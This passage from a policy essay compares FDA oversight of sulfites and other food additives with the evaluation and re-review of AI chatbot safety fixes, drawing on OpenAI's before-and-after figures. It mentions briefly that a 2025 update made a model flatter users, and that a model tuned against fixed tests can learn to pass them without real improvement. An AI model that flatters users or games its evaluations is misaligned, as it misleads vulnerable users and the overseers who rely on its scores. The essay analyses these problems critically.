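Those who say yes argue that a diner who loses crisp lettuce can't reasonably complain if the alternative is another diner's death. On this view, no number of slightly disappointed diners justifies letting someone die. Sensitive people also didn't agree to take the risk, and many don't know they are taking it.

The argument against a ban is that societies routinely accept some deaths in exchange for widespread benefits, as they do with cars and peanuts. A chatbot's benefits can also be much larger than improving the appearance of a salad. It may help one user understand a diagnosis and keep another company after a bereavement. If it sometimes persuades a suicidal person to call for help, a ban could cause more deaths than it prevents.

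This makes the lettuce case a poor precedent for withdrawing a general-purpose chatbot, but a good one for removing a feature that most users would hardly miss, such as excessive flattery. Few people need a model that praises every idea, and those who want warmth can have it without exaggerated claims about their work. GPT-4o was a harder case because its admirers valued the same personality that worried its critics. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for retiring it once another model could provide most of the same help, even though this was a real loss for some users.

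### Is restricting a vulnerable group protection or exclusion?

Restricting only vulnerable users spares everyone else, but places the whole burden on people who may already be isolated. A person with schizophrenia who loses access to a chatbot may also lose a tool for work, study or finding housing. A restriction based on diagnosis would give people a reason to hide their illness from the company and their doctor. It would also restrict a patient who has been stable for twenty years, while leaving access open to an undiagnosed user in the third night of a manic episode.

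Minors are a stronger case for restriction, since the law already limits what they can buy and sign, but not everyone accepts a blanket ban. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that bans and age verification repeat failed approaches to social media and could cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. Critics of the GUARD Act consider its language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) opposes another bill in Congress on civil-liberties grounds.

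Parental control works for children whose parents are attentive and safe to confide in, but children without such parents may be the most likely to seek out a companion chatbot. A default that only a parent can change therefore protects these children from the chatbot but does not address why they wanted one.

Restricting open-ended AI companionship for minors is easier to defend than banning them from chatbots altogether. Supporters of a ban can reply that a lonely 14-year-old is exactly the person a companion chatbot might harm, and that the lack of a better option doesn't make a dangerous one safe. They are right when the product encourages dependence or responds badly to suicidal messages. But that argument doesn't justify keeping the child from a chatbot that answers homework questions and refuses romantic role-play.

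Developers could let adults who know they are vulnerable choose their own restrictions. Some gamblers already ask casinos to refuse them entry, and a person with bipolar disorder could, while well, ask a developer to lock the chatbot at night or switch off its memory. To be useful during a manic episode, the lock would have to stay on even if the person asked to remove it, perhaps for 72 hours or until a chosen relative agreed. This would help only people who know their risk and plan for it, but the company would not have to diagnose anyone, and the decision would stay with the person affected.

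## Checking whether the remedy worked and reviewing the approval again

Whether a regulator, a company or the person at risk chooses a restriction, they have to check afterwards whether fewer people get hurt. The FDA could judge only from its complaint files. AI developers have far more data, but so far they have mostly measured how their systems reply.

### The fall in sulfite reports

FDA received an average of 111 reports of sulfite reactions a year from 1980 to 1987 and about 10 a year from 1996 to mid-1999, a drop of 91 percent. In its 2004 review, FDA suggested that its own rules may have caused part of the drop. Subtracting the reports in both periods from the agency's total of 1,132 gives a rough figure for the years in between.

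| Period | Reports | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 to 1987 | About 890 | 111 |
| 1988 to 1995 | About 210 | 26 |
| 1996 to mid-1999 | 34 | 10 |

The average for the 1980s includes a spike in reports. About 600 of the 890 arrived in less than two years, while television and Congress were paying attention, and only about 40 came after mid-September 1985. Unless FDA removed many duplicates from its totals, reports had fallen to a low level before the ban on sulfites on raw produce took effect in August 1986. Some restaurants had already stopped using sulfites by then, which could explain part of the drop, but the end of the publicity could also explain it.

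If people who had a reaction became a third as likely to report it once news coverage faded, a 91 percent drop in reports would mean that reactions fell by 73 percent. If they became one-eleventh as likely to report it, reactions wouldn't have fallen at all. Complaints about aspartame would make a useful comparison because FDA never banned any of its uses. If those complaints fell just as steeply, fading publicity is probably the main explanation for both declines.

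Patients also learned to avoid sulfites. If they did so by reading labels, the remedy was working as FDA intended. Avoiding sulfites because of a television programme would have kept them just as safe, but that safety would not have been a result of FDA's rules.

Better asthma treatment probably explains less. Doctors prescribed inhaled steroids more widely in the 1990s, and a patient whose asthma is under control may wheeze less after the same dose. But asthma became more common in the United States, and annual deaths from it nearly doubled between 1980 and the mid-1990s. Treatment alone probably did not prevent nine reactions in ten.

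The 34 later reports are probably all the reports FDA received in those years, because the agency's overall total rose by almost exactly that number. The two counts may still not cover the same thing, because FDA described the 34 as reactions to foods with undeclared sulfites, which sounds narrower than the complaints of the 1980s.

The ban can't have produced most of the fall in reports. CSPI attributed only 40 percent of confirmed reactions to fresh produce. If every restaurant had complied and nothing else had changed, the average would have dropped from 111 reports a year to about 67. Something else, such as labels or fading publicity, must have caused the further drop to 10.

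Comparing foods would separate these explanations better than comparing years. If the ban worked, reports about salads should have fallen much further than reports about potatoes, which FDA failed to restrict. Fading publicity would have reduced both by about the same proportion. The ban very likely prevented some attacks, since treated lettuce had set off reactions in supervised tests and restaurants had to stop serving it, but the 91 percent doesn't measure how many.

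### OpenAI's before-and-after figures

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesired replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. A reply counted as undesired if it did not fully comply with the company's own guidelines for good behaviour. OpenAI measured the change in three ways.

| Subject of the conversation | Fall in undesired replies in live use | Automated test: share of good replies before and after | Clinicians' grading: fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o |
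|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 65% | 27%, then 92% | 39% (677 replies) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77%, then 91% | 52% (630 replies) |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50%, then 97% | 42% (507 replies) |

Every number improved, but the columns have different baselines. The live and automated figures are measured against the August 15 version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model. If GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o in August, the clinicians should have seen a larger improvement than OpenAI measured in live use, but they saw a smaller one.

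This may be because OpenAI uses its guides both to train the model and to track its performance. A model can learn to score well under the guides without improving as much by a psychiatrist's standards. The clinicians may also have graded harder conversations.

Disagreement among the clinicians could explain the gap too. They agreed with one another on 71 to 77 percent of replies, and random grading errors make an improvement look smaller than it is. If every reply had a correct grade and each clinician independently got 15 percent of them wrong, two clinicians would agree about 75 percent of the time. If the true share of undesired replies then fell from 40 percent to 10, a drop of three-quarters, these clinicians would record a fall from 43 percent to 22, or about half. The smaller figure therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI's software was too lenient, but the true size of the improvement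 remains very uncertain.

OpenAI also left out the underlying rates in live use, so a 65 percent reduction could mean a fall from 20 percent of replies to 7 percent, or from 2 percent to 0.7 percent.

### Why better replies may not mean fewer people harmed

Someone absorbed in a delusion may exchange dozens of messages in an evening. If 10 percent of replies are bad and the user receives 40, the chance of at least one bad reply is about 99 percent. Cutting the rate by 65 percent, to 3.5 percent, still leaves a 76 percent chance. For a user planning suicide, one bad reply may be enough. If harm instead builds up through repetition, the same improvement cuts the expected number of bad replies from 4 to 1.4, which could help a great deal.

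That calculation spreads the failures evenly, but the remaining bad replies could be concentrated in the longest conversations, among the users most at risk. A reply can also satisfy every guideline without helping the user. Someone who receives a kind message and a helpline number may close the app or take the same question to another company's chatbot.

OpenAI can count bad replies but rarely learns what happened to the people who read them, whereas the FDA counted injuries without knowing how much sulfite people had eaten.

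An outside audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues in August 2026, which used simulated patients, found that newer chatbots generally replied more safely than older ones. This supports OpenAI's claim that replies improved, but it can't confirm the 65 percent figure, which OpenAI calculated from private conversations using its own definitions. Even when a model replies better, other protections can fail. An outside report that Chakarian covered in October 2026 found that teen safeguards had failed to alert parents.

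### Designing a better check

A developer could learn much more by releasing a fix to randomly chosen users first and everyone else a few weeks later. Publicity and the season would affect both groups alike, so a difference between them would probably come from the fix. The second group would wait only a few weeks, but that is too long if the old version is giving people suicide instructions. In that case, the developer should release the fix to everyone at once and accept weaker evidence.

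The developer should say in advance which outcome will decide whether the fix worked. OpenAI published nine results and put the live-use figures at the top of its announcement. All nine improved, so leading with any of them would have shown progress, but if OpenAI had led with the clinicians' grades, it would have reported an improvement of 39 to 52 percent. When some results improve and others worsen, a developer that chooses the outcome afterwards can present a failed fix as a success.

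Checking only the sensitive group is easier and more informative. Suppose one high-risk user in 1,000 goes to hospital in a psychiatric emergency each month, and the fix halves that rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference within a month, the developer needs about 47,000 high-risk users with the fix and as many without it. If it compares all users, and the fix halves a rate of one in 100,000, it needs about 4.7 million in each group. Linking chatbot accounts to hospital records would require consent, which the developer could conceivably get from 94,000 people but hardly from more than nine million.

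The check should also look for harm caused by the fix. OpenAI did some of this for its safety summaries, which are notes on earlier warning signs, and found that in ordinary chats users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. It would also be worth checking whether people in distress confide less or leave for a product with weaker safeguards.

Finally, someone outside the company needs enough access to reach a different conclusion from the developer's. An independent group could write test conversations that the developer never sees, run them on the old and new models, and publish the results whatever they show. The developer would have to keep the old model running for this after customers have moved to the new one. Approved researchers could also read a sample of consenting users' transcripts in a secure facility, with names removed.

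### How FDA reopens an old approval

A check may show that the original approval of a product was wrong, and then somebody has to reopen it. Butylated hydroxyanisole (BHA), a preservative that stops fats from going off, shows how long that can take. FDA declared it generally recognized as safe in 1958 and also approved it as a food additive in 1961. In 1990 a doctor petitioned the agency to ban it, and the government's National Toxicology Program has since listed it as "reasonably anticipated" to cause cancer in humans, based on animal studies. FDA had still not answered the petition 36 years later, according to *Statement on FDA request for information on food additive BHA* (2026) from EWG, a group that campaigns against such chemicals.

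FDA finally began to reassess BHA in February 2026. In May it added two more additives, BHT and azodicarbonamide, and completed a permanent programme for reviewing chemicals already in food. Staff look for signs of danger in sources such as scientific studies, news reports and adverse event reports, and rank the chemicals that need attention. The agency then publishes a yearly work plan, asks for data on each chemical, and issues a preliminary assessment for comment before the final one, according to Covington's *FDA Takes Key Steps to Advance Post-Market Safety Assessments of Food Chemicals* (2026). As of May 12, FDA listed BHA at the scientific assessment stage and had not decided whether to restrict it.

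The ranking determines how soon a danger to a few people gets attention. Versar's *External Letter Peer Review of FDA's Post-market Assessment Prioritization Tool* (2025) collects five experts' comments on a draft of the scoring system. The draft had four public health criteria, one of which was danger to a susceptible subpopulation, and three other criteria, including public confidence. FDA was considering giving the two sets equal weight and dividing each set's weight equally among its criteria. Danger to a susceptible group would then have made up one-eighth of the total score, and public confidence one-sixth. One reviewer questioned whether scientific and subjective criteria belonged in a single score. FDA later said it had revised the scoring to focus on public health outcomes.

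FDA assesses a chemical immediately, ahead of others, if there is evidence that an approved additive causes cancer or if another regulator's safety assessment finds adverse effects, according to Food Safety Magazine. Since 1958, the Delaney Clause has barred food additives that cause cancer in people or animals, and Congress later applied the same rule to colourings. FDA cited the clause in November 2026 when it withdrew old permissions for solvents used in colourings, according to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives* (2026). No similar clause covers substances that are harmless to most people but can kill a few.

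Sulfites were not on FDA's May 2026 list, but the list isn't complete, so FDA may be examining them anyway. EFSA, the European food safety agency, raised a safety concern about sulfites in 2022. That looks very much like the kind of foreign finding that should trigger an immediate assessment.

### The 2026 proposal on GRAS notices

FDA can't reassess an ingredient it doesn't know about. According to Kelley Drye's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026), the agency estimates that companies may be selling more than 1,000 substances based on their own private conclusions that the substances are safe. One example is tara flour, which entered food without FDA review and was the subject of hundreds of illness reports in 2022.

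FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), proposed on August 11, 2026, would require companies to tell the agency about such conclusions. Morrison Foerster's *FDA Publishes Proposed Rule to Mandate GRAS Notification* (2026) sets out the details. For a new use, a company would have to describe the substance, how it is made, how much people are likely to eat, and the evidence that it is safe. For a use already on the market, the company would have one year to send a shorter notice without the safety analysis. FDA would have 45 days to decide whether to file a full notice, then 180 days to evaluate it, which it could extend to 360.

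A company could start selling before it sent the notice and continue while FDA read it, so this would not be premarket approval. A company that sent nothing would face no new penalty, though FDA would consider the omission when choosing what to review. FDA would have learned from a notice about tara flour what it was and how companies planned to use it, but they could still have sold it.

The proposal would also change how FDA exempts substances people consume in tiny amounts. The current cut-off is half a part per billion of the diet, or about 1.5 micrograms a day for someone who consumes 3 kilograms of food and drink. The new cut-off would be 0.025 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day, which is still 1.5 micrograms for a 60 kg adult but only 0.25 for a 10 kg toddler. It would adjust for body weight but not for unusual sensitivity.

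It would do little about sulfites in any case, because it would exempt uses that an FDA regulation already lists as GRAS, and the regulations list sulfites.

It is unclear whether FDA has the power to require notices. In 2016 it wrote that it lacked "express statutory authority" to do so, as Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More* (2026) points out. It now relies on its general rule-making power and its authority over food additives. The court that upheld the voluntary system in 2021 said that changing it was up to Congress, according to Akin's *A New Recipe for GRAS* (2026). But the court was deciding whether the law forced FDA to require notices, and the law may allow FDA to require them without forcing it to.

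FDA may also lack the staff to evaluate notices as fast as they arrive, in which case companies would have met their obligation even though many notices remained unread.

The comment period closes on December 9, 2026, and the voluntary system stays in place until FDA issues a final rule. Companies would then have about 20 months to comply with the main requirement. If FDA issued the rule in mid-2027, they would have to comply by early 2029.

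### When an AI system has to be reviewed again

Regulators have reason to reopen a decision when the product has changed or when people have learned something new about it. Sulfites needed a second review because of new knowledge and a change in how people ate them. AI law deals more thoroughly with changes to the product than with new knowledge about it.

| Rule or practice | What prompts another review | Who carries it out | Does it cover general-purpose chatbots? |
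|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A "substantial modification" | The provider or a notified body | Rarely |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | A continuing duty to assess and reduce risks | The developer, supervised by the AI Office | Yes, if built on such a model |
| FDA device rules | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | FDA, unless it approved a plan for the change | Only if the chatbot is a device |
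| Developers' own policies | A new model | The developer | Yes |

Under Article 72 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as people use it. This data could reveal harm even if the system hasn't changed. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Most of these duties now start in December 2027.

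If only a substantial change triggers a new review, a provider can make twenty small changes and end up with a very different system without triggering one. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter users, was a routine revision, for example.

The FDA's approach to AI devices handles gradual change better. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and what could go wrong. If a company plans to retrain its tumour detector every quarter, the plan can require each new version to match the old one in every patient group, not just on average. A version that passes can go to hospitals without another application, but one that falls outside the plan may need a new review. A chatbot developer could publish a similar plan, with a minimum score for conversations involving psychosis, and let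 outsiders see whether each release met it.

Developers currently decide for themselves which tests a new model must pass. OpenAI's wider set of standard tests makes a repeat of April 2025 less likely, but the company can change the set without asking anyone.

### Does a fix survive the next model?

A fix to a chatbot can be lost when the model is replaced, whereas FDA's salad-bar rule still applies when a restaurant buys new sulfite powder. Clinicians helped OpenAI train better behaviour into GPT-5, but engineers who build a successor have to train that behaviour in again and check that the training worked. An update can also remove a protection by accident, as the April 2025 update probably did.

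Small risks of this kind add up. If each update has a 10 percent chance of breaking a particular safeguard, the chance that at least one of six updates will break it is 47 percent.

Safeguards outside the model are easier to carry over to a new model. In May 2026 OpenAI tested its safety summaries on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, in cases where the warning signs were spread across several conversations. Its measure of safe replies improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. Within a single long conversation, OpenAI's updates had improved the measure by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. Although OpenAI ran these tests itself, on deliberately difficult cases, they are reasonable evidence that the summaries can help more than one model. The summaries do not yet cover delusions, so the tests provide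 no evidence about safeguards for them.

Tests also become less useful over time. A model that already scores 97 percent has little room to show improvement, and engineers who keep tuning a model against the same questions will eventually teach it to pass those questions. But if the developer replaces them, it can no longer compare this year's score with last year's. The simplest solution is to run the old and new tests once on both last year's model and this year's, so that a change in the test isn't mistaken for a change in safety.

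### Should a review have a fixed date?

The history of BHA is a strong argument for a fixed review date. Everyone who might have reopened the decision could wait for somebody else to do it, and FDA could leave a petition unanswered for decades. A small group of sensitive people rarely has the lawyers or the numbers to force a review. With a fixed date, nobody has to prove harm before the review begins. EU law required EFSA to re-evaluate every additive approved before 2009, so EFSA reviewed sulfites again in 2016 without a new scandal.

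Opponents can reply that reviews take staff away from more urgent work. Two of the bills in Congress that Akin describes would make FDA reassess at least ten substances or groups of substances every three years. At that minimum pace, reviewing 1,000 individual substances would take 300 years. Strict rotation would be foolish when some substances are obviously more worrying than others. A distant date can also become an excuse to postpone action, and EFSA missed the 2020 deadline for its own programme. EU certificates for medical devices last at most five years, but in December 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping that limit to reduce the burden on manufacturers.

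For chatbots, a review date soon after the remedy makes more sense than one several years away, which would be nearly useless because the developer will have replaced the model by then. A developer that limits night-time use or changes how its chatbot answers suicidal messages could be required to publish how the change affected high-risk users after six months, and to repeat the check whenever it replaces the model. New evidence of serious harm should still bring the review forward.

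Missing the date also needs to have a consequence, since companies never filled the gaps in EFSA's sulfite data. If a developer misses it, an outside body could run the check at the developer's expense, and the developer might have to delay releasing its next model until the results are in.
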